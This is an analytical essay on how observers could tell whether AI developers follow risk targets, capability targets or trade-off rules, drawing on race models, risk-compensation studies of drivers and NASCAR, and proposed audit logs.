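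That calculation assumes that the offer is sincere. A developer that expects its rivals to refuse gives up almost nothing by making one. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree, a process that the Council on Foreign Relations calls extremely complex. Strict conditions make it less likely that a developer will have to keep its word. But a sincere developer would want them too, since a pause that left out a capable rival would leave q high.

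An offer is stronger evidence if the developer gives something up to make an agreement more likely. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called on leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Evaluators inside a company could help its rivals confirm that it had slowed down, so a company that planned to cheat would have a reason to keep them out. But the companies may also have made the commitment to win customers' trust or avoid stricter regulation.

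*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, within a span of nine hours, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development. This made it harder for any of them to argue that the other three would never agree to slow down. A company that still refused would have to explain whether it doubted the others' sincerity, doubted that anyone could check whether they had slowed down, or was worried about someone else, such as a developer in China. Outsiders could learn something about the company's estimate of q from any of these answers.

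## Allowing for commercial constraints

An AI developer that goes ahead with a risky model may be responding partly to how much money it would lose by waiting. Similarly, a restaurant owner who notices a faint smell of gas an hour before opening would close and call an engineer on a quiet Monday, but might open anyway on Valentine's Day, when every table is booked. He is equally afraid of an explosion on both days, but closing on Valentine's Day costs him more.

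### How the cost of waiting raises the threshold

In the first version of the go-ahead rule, G was the gain from a successful release compared with holding back, so it included any losses the developer avoided by not waiting. To separate these, let D be the delay cost, meaning whatever the developer expects to lose by waiting. G is now only the gain from the model itself. If holding back carries no risk of catastrophe, the developer goes ahead when:

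(1 - p) × G - p × L > -D

Rearranging gives:

p < (G + D)/(G + L)

Suppose G is 10 and L is 1,000. If the developer loses nothing by waiting, it goes ahead at any perceived risk below 10/1,010, or 0.99%. If it loses 10 by waiting, the threshold doubles to 20/1,010, or 1.98%. The developer's risk tolerance for this decision has doubled, but it still considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as a success is good. An observer who knew G but didn't know about D would infer that L was only 495, and would underestimate by about half how much the developer cares about catastrophe.

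The cost also depends on how long the developer waits. Suppose waiting costs 2.5 a week, the perceived risk is 2%, and a safety test would remove that risk. If the test takes two weeks, D is 5 and the threshold is 1.49%, so the developer waits. If it takes eight weeks, D is 20 and the threshold is 2.97%, so the developer goes ahead. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of caution than a two-month pause would be.

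Competition could account for most of a company's reluctance to delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three companies that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the total danger by 8.3 points, on a scale close to percentage points when risks are small. Without a contest for commercial leadership, each company would refuse the delay only if it reduced the danger by less than 0.75 points. An observer who ignored the contest would therefore misjudge the companies' risk tolerance by a factor of 11. Gan assumed the companies' speed and calculated how strong the contest must be to produce it, so these figures illustrate how large the effect could be but don't measure it.

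Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, provides some evidence about the company's commercial position. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It was clearly not about to run out of money. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it built AI that could improve itself. Either could give a company with plenty of cash a commercial reason not to wait.

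### When waiting is no longer an option

A commercial constraint can make waiting impossible for a developer, not just expensive. Suppose a small developer has enough money for three months, a safety test would take six, and nobody will lend to it. It can release its model untested or close. If it releases the model, an observer learns only that it preferred the risk to going out of business. If it runs out of money before the release, it will stop training whatever its managers think of the danger, so an observer can't infer their risk tolerance from the halt.

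Governments can also remove developers' options. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and a version of Mythos for selected organizations. These withdrawals are therefore evidence of the government's caution rather than Anthropic's.

A request is different because a company can refuse it and accept the consequences. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpenAI in Stop-and-Go US Traffic since 'The Blip 2.0'* cites a report that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model over security concerns. An observer could learn something about OpenAI's risk tolerance from its response, but only after estimating how much a refusal would have harmed the company.

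### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Competition can also make a company look indifferent to catastrophe when it isn't. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe.

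*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes an earlier version of the model in which finishing times are partly random. The chance of catastrophe depends on how the winner divided its resources. A catastrophe hurts every firm; if there is none, the winner takes a prize.

Splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that a firm's cuts to safety matter only if it wins the race, which happens half the time with two evenly matched firms but only a tenth of the time with ten. With more rivals, extra speed also improves a firm's chance of winning by less, which partly offsets this effect.

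When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 1,000, and the risk is 12% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is:

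0.88 × 100 - 0.12 × 1,000 = -32

If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and faces the same danger, so its expected value is -120. Winning leaves it 88 better off, although it would be better off still if nobody built AGI. An observer who thought the firm could prevent AGI by staying out would expect it to accept a risk of no more than 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Seeing it accept 12%, the observer would wrongly conclude that the firm cared less about catastrophe than it does.

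*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible at an expected loss. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, so a firm that kept going as the stakes rose would not necessarily have a high tolerance for risk.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that all competitors choose the same level of dangerous activity even if they value the prize differently. An observer who saw only their activity couldn't tell which competitor wanted the prize most. In that model, where disaster occurs if someone crosses an unknown threshold, adding competitors makes each one less reckless. In the Chicago model, more competition has the opposite effect on safety. Correcting for competition therefore requires knowing how the danger arises as well as how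 many rivals there are.

These incentives also make it harder to interpret companies' calls for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules to reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for regulation while spending billions on the race could be acting consistently, and it need not be unusually cautious.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people's attitudes to risk predicted their choices in a simple race. Online participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did.

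After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. When it ended, the leader won a prize but could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

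Before the race, participants picked one of six gambles, ranging from safe to risky, which is a standard way to measure attitudes to risk. Their choice of gamble did not significantly predict whether they would choose Unsafe. If anything, people who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, the odds of choosing Unsafe would be about 8% higher for people who picked the riskiest gamble than for those who picked the safest, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

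Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference either. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the regression results point this way.)

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the participant's. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

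The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position in advance.

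The result about the gambles matters most for studying AI developers, because an observer who tried to infer these participants' attitudes to risk from how they raced would have learned almost nothing. But the participants risked only their own small payoffs, and company managers deciding about a catastrophe might think harder about the risk. Every group also faced a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how the participants would have behaved without competition.

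### How scarcity can look like a change in attitude

A decision-maker can also seem to change its attitude to risk when only its resources have changed. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AI agents that must stop if their budget reaches zero. The agents maximize their total reward and have no built-in preference for or against risk.

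In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a person satisfied. The person will leave if satisfaction reaches zero, and it currently stands at 10. The assistant has three possible answers:

| Answer | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average if it can lose only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | +1 | +1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of -20 | +7 | +8 |
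| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of -100 | +4.5 | +9 |

If only one round is left, the assistant gives the very detailed answer. It can't lose more than the 10 it has, so a possible loss of 100 is no worse than a loss of 20. If satisfaction is low but many rounds remain, it asks for more detail, because it would lose all its future rewards if the person left. If satisfaction is high, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average result.

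A company could behave in the same way. It might gamble if it were weeks from bankruptcy, play it safe if it were short of money but expected years of profit, and choose the option with the best average outcome if it were rich. An observer would see three attitudes to risk, even though the company's goal never changed. The comparison is loose, since companies can raise more money and their managers may care about people outside the company. Anthropic's cash reserves suggest that it was not close to bankruptcy in late 2026.

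The example also shows why larger penalties may not make a company more careful. If the possible loss in the table rose from 100 to 1,000, the assistant would make the same choice in the last round. Similarly, a company can't pay more than it is worth, so raising a fine beyond that amount doesn't increase the company's own expected loss, however much harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

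### Restraint for other reasons

So far, hidden constraints have made developers look bolder than they are, but they can also make developers look more cautious. If waiting saves a company money or trouble, D is negative. With G at 10 and L at 1,000, a saving of 5 (D = −5) lowers the threshold from 0.99% to 0.50%. The company then appears to care about catastrophe twice as much as it does.

GovAI studied 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 cases in which a company delayed a model in the EU or the UK relative to the US, or never released it there. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine more seemed to have practical causes, such as a lack of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product. Treating these delays as signs of caution about catastrophe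 would therefore be very misleading. The study can't show how often companies delay models everywhere at once, and caution might play a larger part in those decisions.

Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped its video model, Sora, partly to free scarce computing power for other uses. It also reports Amodei's view that losing some customers in the short term is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. A company that buys computing power this cautiously may later have to restrict a new model because it can't serve everyone who wants it. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* discusses Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. It suggests that computing limits may have slowed the model while safety concerns shaped the final decision, but it offers little evidence for how much each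 mattered.

A company might also pause because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity after a security breach, even if its managers think a catastrophe is almost impossible. Or it might look careful while waiting for others to take the risks and make the mistakes first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost.

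### Changes that could separate constraint from tolerance

An outside event can help if it changes a developer's constraints while leaving its beliefs and values alone. Each of the following could do this, but only under demanding conditions:

| Outside change | What it could alter | What it would have to leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New funding | The danger of running out of money | Perceived risk, the models the company can afford to build, and pressure from investors |
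| Stock listing | Pressure for sales and a good reputation | Perceived risk, the quality of safeguards, and rivals' pace |
| New law | The cost of releasing a model or of waiting | Perceived risk, rivals' behavior, and the freedom to choose either option |
| Rival's setback | The position the company would lose by waiting | Perceived risk and the value of winning |

New funding rarely meets these conditions, because money also buys computing power. In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. A well-funded company could therefore take more risk than before without becoming more tolerant of risk. Funding that only replaced money about to run out would be a better test.

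Anthropic's stock market listing shows how several changes can happen at once. In September 2026, shortly before it filed to go public, the company said that safeguards in its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this commercially friendly message with OpenAI's more sober one. Anthropic may have been trying to please customers before selling shares. It may also have seen a chance to win customers from a more cautious rival, or have built safeguards that raised fewer false alarms. Investor pressure may be limited anyway, since Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control.

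A stock market listing also produces new documents, but these don't necessarily reveal how much risk the company perceives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But a company has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, and a warning that something could happen doesn't show how likely its managers think it is.

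Laws are more useful for inferring a developer's risk tolerance when they differ between places. In 2024, Anthropic released the web version of its Claude 3 Opus model in the EU 71 days later than in the US, although developers in both places could use the model from the start. The company almost certainly didn't think that web access was more likely to lead to a catastrophe in the EU, so its risk tolerance can't explain the delay. A new law that applied everywhere would be harder to learn from because it would also restrain the company's rivals.

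After a rival's setback, a company could lose less by waiting, even if it minds the risk as much as before. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low compared with the profits from further progress, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too. A firm in the second case could race for months and then stop as soon as its rival did, without any change in its preferences.

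OpenAI's pause in August 2026 might have provided such a test for Anthropic, which did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. But OpenAI paused after a security breach, and news of the breach could have changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk. Two weeks may also have been too short to reduce the commercial cost of waiting by much. A long delay at a rival for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a data center fire, would be easier to interpret.

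## Testing a risk target against a capability target

To tell whether a developer has a risk target or a capability target, an observer needs a change that the developer would respond to differently under each. A data center fire at a rival would be easy to interpret, but the developer would probably carry on as before under either target. The observer also needs to write down the predicted responses in advance, because almost any decision is easy to explain afterward.

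The test has five steps:

1. Choose a change that comes from outside the developer and alters only one thing, such as how safe a model of a given capability is.
2. Before the change, record what the developer believes about the risk and what it plans to build.
3. Work out what it would do next under each rule.
4. Watch what it does over a period chosen in advance.
5. Compare its decisions with the predictions, and estimate how much more likely they are under one rule than under another.

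### Predictions for four changes

The three developers from the earlier example each build a system with C = 1 at a risk of 39% when S = 2. Each of four changes happens to them separately.

A safety advance that adds no capability doubles S to 4, as before. When the news about risk is bad, the developers learn that S is only 1.5. A rival's setback makes the rival less likely to build something dangerous, so holding back becomes more attractive. In Trammell's model, this is roughly like raising k, say from 1 to 1.5. Cheaper computing power makes each unit of capability more profitable, say by a quarter. The trade-off developer then maximizes exp(-C/S) × (1.25C + k), so its best choice is C = S - k/1.25, or 1.2.

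| Change | Risk target of 39% | Trade-off rule, k = 1 | Capability target of C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advance that adds no capability | C rises to 2, risk 39% | C rises to 3, risk 53% | C stays at 1, risk 22% |
| Bad news about risk | C falls to 0.75, risk 39% | C falls to 0.5, risk 28% | C stays at 1, risk 49% |
| Rival's setback | C stays at 1, risk 39% | C falls to 0.5, risk 22% | C stays at 1, risk 39% |
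| Cheaper computing power | C stays at 1, risk 39% | C rises to 1.2, risk 45% | C stays at 1, risk 39% |

The risk target and the capability target give different predictions only in the first two rows. In those rows, the risk target and the trade-off rule predict changes in the same direction. In the last two rows, the trade-off rule's predictions differ from those of both targets.

An observer who combines the rows may not need to know how much S has changed. If a developer builds more after a safety advance, it probably doesn't have a capability target. If it then ignores a rival's setback, it probably isn't following a trade-off rule either.

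Some of these predictions depend on details of the rule. After a rival's setback, a developer whose risk target covers everyone's systems could build more because the total risk has fallen, while a developer whose capability target is to stay six months ahead of that rival could slow down. Cheaper computing power would also lead a developer with a risk target to build more if money, rather than risk, had been holding it back.

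A developer's response to bad news is harder to interpret than the table suggests. A developer with a capability target may pause for two weeks if its schedule allows, so an observer has to wait to see whether it eventually builds something less capable. A developer with a risk target may add safeguards instead of reducing capability. If it spent enough on them to bring S back to 2, it could keep C at 1, and an observer who watched only its capability would think it had a capability target.

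The test also fails for a developer already at the limit of useful capability, because that developer won't increase capability after a safety advance, whichever rule it follows. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with the researcher Robert Trager to build an interactive version of a model of AI competition, makes the same point about companies racing each other.

### Risk compensation on the road

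Researchers have run versions of this test on drivers for decades. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) gives a simple way to express the results:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody alters their behavior, and f measures how much people's responses add to or offset that change. If engineers expect deaths to fall by 10% and they fall by only 4%, f is -0.6, meaning drivers have offset 60% of the improvement. After a safety advance, f is 0 for a developer with a capability target and -1 for one with a risk target. For the trade-off developer in the table, f is about -1.8 because its risk rises.

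In one experiment, researchers switched a car's acceleration between normal and reduced. The same drivers practiced with each setting, so they knew what the car could do, and then chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Normal acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the improvement.

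Peltzman's 1975 study had none of these advantages. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman compared actual deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and found essentially no reduction. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had increased.

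Peltzman could compare the periods before and after the rules began, but he had to predict from other trends what would have happened without them. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations were unstable when reconstructed and that he had left out important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, judged his conclusions unwarranted. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

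In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask a student who submitted it today to redo it. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how large the response is in particular cases.

Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* uses a better source of variation. New York passed the first US seat belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at different times over the next 13 years, so the paper could compare states that had just passed a law with states that hadn't. It also looks separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts led to more pedestrian deaths, the likely reason would be worse driving.

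Cohen and Einav found that seat belts saved people in cars. Earlier studies had found more deaths where more people wore belts, but people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Once Cohen and Einav allowed for this, the apparent harm to people outside cars was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. The engineers could have expected too much from belts, but someone who trusted the government's figure might attribute the gap to reckless driving instead.

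Even detailed data on individuals can fail to settle the question. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. They found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

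That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They estimated that airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, and only 16 accidents in their original sample caused an evident injury or worse. They compared the 20% with an engineering prediction of up to 40%, but elsewhere in the paper they give the prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Compared with the 20% prediction for injuries, their estimate would imply no compensation.

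The study also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags. Similarly, the AI companies that adopt a new safety method first may already be the most careful, so comparing them with companies that don't adopt it would be misleading. Random assignment avoids this problem. Science Serving Society describes a study in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The brakes made no overall difference to the number of crashes, though the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented.

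### Risk compensation on the racetrack

NASCAR, the main American stock car racing organization, allows a better test because it sets the safety rules and records every race. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) uses NASCAR data to measure recklessness more directly than ordinary accident statistics allow. Sobel told Insurance Journal that he and Nesbit could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

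Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports a study of races from 1972 to 1993, which found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. To check that drivers who ran only a few races weren't responsible for the result, the study also looked at five drivers with long careers. They too had more accidents as cars got safer.

Drivers did respond to safer cars, but only slightly. If each crash became 10% less likely to injure a driver and the number of crashes rose by 2%, injuries would still fall by about 8%. Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes Sobel and Nesbit's conclusion that total injuries fell.

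Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the introduction of the HANS device, which stops a driver's head from whipping forward in a crash. They compared races before and after the introduction and found strong evidence of more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the device doesn't protect. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, quotes their description of the device as a "radical and discrete safety improvement". A sudden change like this is easier to study than a gradual one because fewer other things have time to change.

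But other things did change. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* says that NASCAR required the device in 2001 and that tracks began replacing their concrete walls in 2002. The star driver Dale Earnhardt's death in a 2001 race could also have made other drivers more cautious. A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), Maness found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, and that the HANS device, the new walls and a safer car design together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

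*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so drivers may have fully offset the changes by taking more risks.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests why racing drivers might respond more to safety improvements than ordinary drivers do. Driving slightly faster can greatly improve a racing driver's chance of winning, while a commuter saves only a few minutes. AI developers that compete closely may be more like racing drivers. But most of the road and racing results lie between no compensation and full compensation, which neither a capability target nor a strict risk target predicts. A trade-off rule fits them better, if the people following it have little left to gain from taking more risk.

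### What spoils the test for AI

The first difficulty is finding a safety advance that doesn't also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Trammell suggests that this training makes models more reliable and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, which would be risk compensation. But he distinguishes that effect from the possibility that the training itself helped developers build more advanced models.

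Suppose a developer with a capability target adopts a method that doubles S and also makes any model 20% more useful. If the developer keeps to its planned model, C rises from 1 to 1.2 even though nobody decided to take more risk. An observer could mistake this for compensation. Better security against model theft would be easier to interpret, because it reduces some risks without improving the model's answers. For a method that also improves the model, the developer would have to estimate how useful the planned model would be with and without it.

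The lag that Trammell describes also makes timing a problem. Drivers may take years to realize that their cars are safer, for example by noticing that fewer of their friends get hurt. The first reaction to a change can also be temporary. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Deaths returned to their old level within two years. Someone who studied only the first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

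A sensible way to see how an AI developer responds to a safety advance is to look at the first model whose size it could still have changed when it learned of the advance. Developers may commit to computing power and staff long before a training run begins, so earlier models will reflect plans made before the advance. Much later models will also reflect many other changes.

Capability tends to rise whichever kind of target a developer has, as computing power gets cheaper and training methods improve. Even a developer with a capability target may set a higher one for next year. If its next model is more capable, the observer needs to know whether the increase is larger than the developer had planned.

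A comparison group would help. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) studied systems that can brake automatically or warn drivers who drift out of their lane. Carmakers added these to different versions of the same car at different times. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got them in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version didn't get them. Using accident records from Texas, the paper estimated that the systems reduced accidents by over half. That estimate is a net effect that includes any change in how people drove, so it doesn't show how much drivers compensated.

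A similar comparison for AI would require two developers to adopt the same safety method at different times, for reasons unrelated to their attitudes to risk. This is unlikely when the method is published and everyone can use it immediately. A delay caused by incompatible software would be more useful for the comparison than one caused by cautious management.

Outsiders also rarely hear about canceled projects. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) criticizes a similar gap in road safety research. Police reports cover only drivers who crashed, so researchers who rely on them can't see the crashes that careful driving prevented. Maheshri and Winston consider this a fatal flaw in studies of what causes accidents.

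A list of released AI models similarly omits cancelled projects. Suppose a developer with a risk target starts ten projects and cancels four after bad news, while one with a capability target starts six and finishes them all. If neither announces cancellations, outsiders will see six models from each. Developers may also choose which cancellations to reveal. A company that wants a reputation for caution has a reason to publicize a pause for safety, while one worried about its investors has a reason to keep it quiet.

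Finally, developers respond to how safe they think a method is, whether or not they are right. Science Serving Society describes a study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings. Drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. But few drivers know about the protective beams inside their car doors, so the beams can hardly affect how they drive.

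The test can still work if a developer consistently misjudges S. A developer with a risk target of 39% that always thinks S is twice its true value will choose C = S instead of half of S. Its actual risk will be 63%, but it will still double C when S doubles. A mistake about the new method is a bigger problem, because a developer that doesn't believe S has doubled will leave C unchanged and appear to have a capability target.

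### How many cases an observer would need

Because capability usually rises anyway, a rise after a safety advance is weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a rise is 0.9 if the developer has a risk target and 0.7 if it has a capability target. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the problem. Observing a rise multiplies the odds in favor of a risk target by:

0.9/0.7 = 1.29

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 would turn even odds into a probability of about 95%. If the cases are independent, their ratios multiply, so 11 rises in a row give a ratio of about 16, and 12 give just over 20.

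Twelve cases would be enough only if all of them showed a rise, and a developer with a risk target would produce 12 rises in a row only 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12 is 0.28). Each case without a rise has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.3, or one-third, which cancels out more than four rises. An observer would therefore need about 26 cases on average, which would take 13 years if suitable safety advances came twice a year.

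The cases are probably not independent either. If one large order of computer chips explains why six models in a row were more capable, those six cases may provide little more evidence than one.

Collecting more informative cases would be much better. Suppose the observer knows what capability level the developer planned and checks whether the developer raised it within six months of adopting the new method. A developer with a risk target might do so with probability 0.6, and one with a capability target with probability only 0.1. One case in which the developer raised the level would then give a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of a risk target, and two independent cases would give 36.

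### The records a decisive test would need

To get evidence of this quality, a developer or an independent auditor would have to keep a log of decisions as they happened. Each entry in it would deal with a particular weakness of the test:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every project above a set amount of computing power, before it starts | Canceled projects stay in the data |
| The planned capability, release date and number of users for each model | Shows whether the developer changed its plans or capability rose as expected |
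| Managers' estimates of the risk from the planned model, from a less capable one and from holding back | Shows perceived risk and counterfactual risk |
| How much safer managers think a new method makes a model of the same capability | Separates perceived safety from actual safety |
| How much more useful the method makes that model | Separates compensation from a direct gain in capability |
| What prevents the developer from building something more capable | Shows whether it has room to respond |
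| The last date on which it could change each plan | Shows when to look for a response |
| Changes in funding, computing costs and rivals' progress | Helps rule out other explanations |
| The final decision, the options rejected and the latest risk estimates | Allows a comparison with the predictions |

The auditor should store dated copies that the developer can't edit, since managers could otherwise change their old estimates to fit what they did. An outside register would also make it harder for the developer to leave out an embarrassing project. The developer could keep technical details confidential, as long as the auditor could check them.

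A developer that knew about the test could record an unrealistically ambitious plan and then take credit for cutting it. To check for this, the auditor could compare the plan with the developer's orders for computing power, customer contracts and the number of staff assigned to the project, because these cost money to fake.

A large developer could copy the Munich taxi study by giving a new safety tool to a random half of its product teams first. If those teams then proposed more ambitious products than the others, the tool would be the likely cause. But this would only show how product teams respond, and the executives who approve the largest training runs might respond differently.

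Suppose a company, Cedar, keeps a full log. It plans a model at level 50 on a capability scale, estimates the risk at 2%, and has the resources to build a much more capable one. It then adopts a security method that it believes halves the risk at every level without making the model more useful. If it stays at level 50 and accepts the lower risk of 1%, it probably has a capability target. If it moves to level 100, where it again estimates the risk at 2%, it could have a risk target or a trade-off rule that happens to give the same answer. Suppose a fire later destroys a rival's data center. If Cedar then cuts its plan from level 100 to level 80, although its estimate of the risk at each level hasn't changed, a trade-off rule is the better explanation. If it stays at level 100, the evidence favors a risk target.

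## Testing for incoherence

Every prediction for Cedar assumed that the company was following a stable rule. Suppose instead that it planned a model at level 100, cut the plan to level 30 a month later, and then went back to level 100, while its beliefs and circumstances stayed the same. An observer might conclude that Cedar had no rule. But someone else could reply that Cedar likes to alternate and that its plans fit this preference perfectly.

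### Why any behavior can look rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a reply of this kind is always available. They were studying machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation, so it represents the person's goals. The planner, p, turns those goals into behavior, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy, π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

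p(R) = π

The observer sees only the behavior and wants to know the goals. But for any goals at all, some planner would lead from them to the same behavior. Three extreme explanations fit every company:

- **No goals:** the company wants nothing, and its planner would produce the same decisions whatever it wanted.
- **Perfect success:** the company gives a score of 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else, and it always chooses the highest score.
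- **Perfect failure:** the company gives a score of -1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else, and it always chooses the lowest score.

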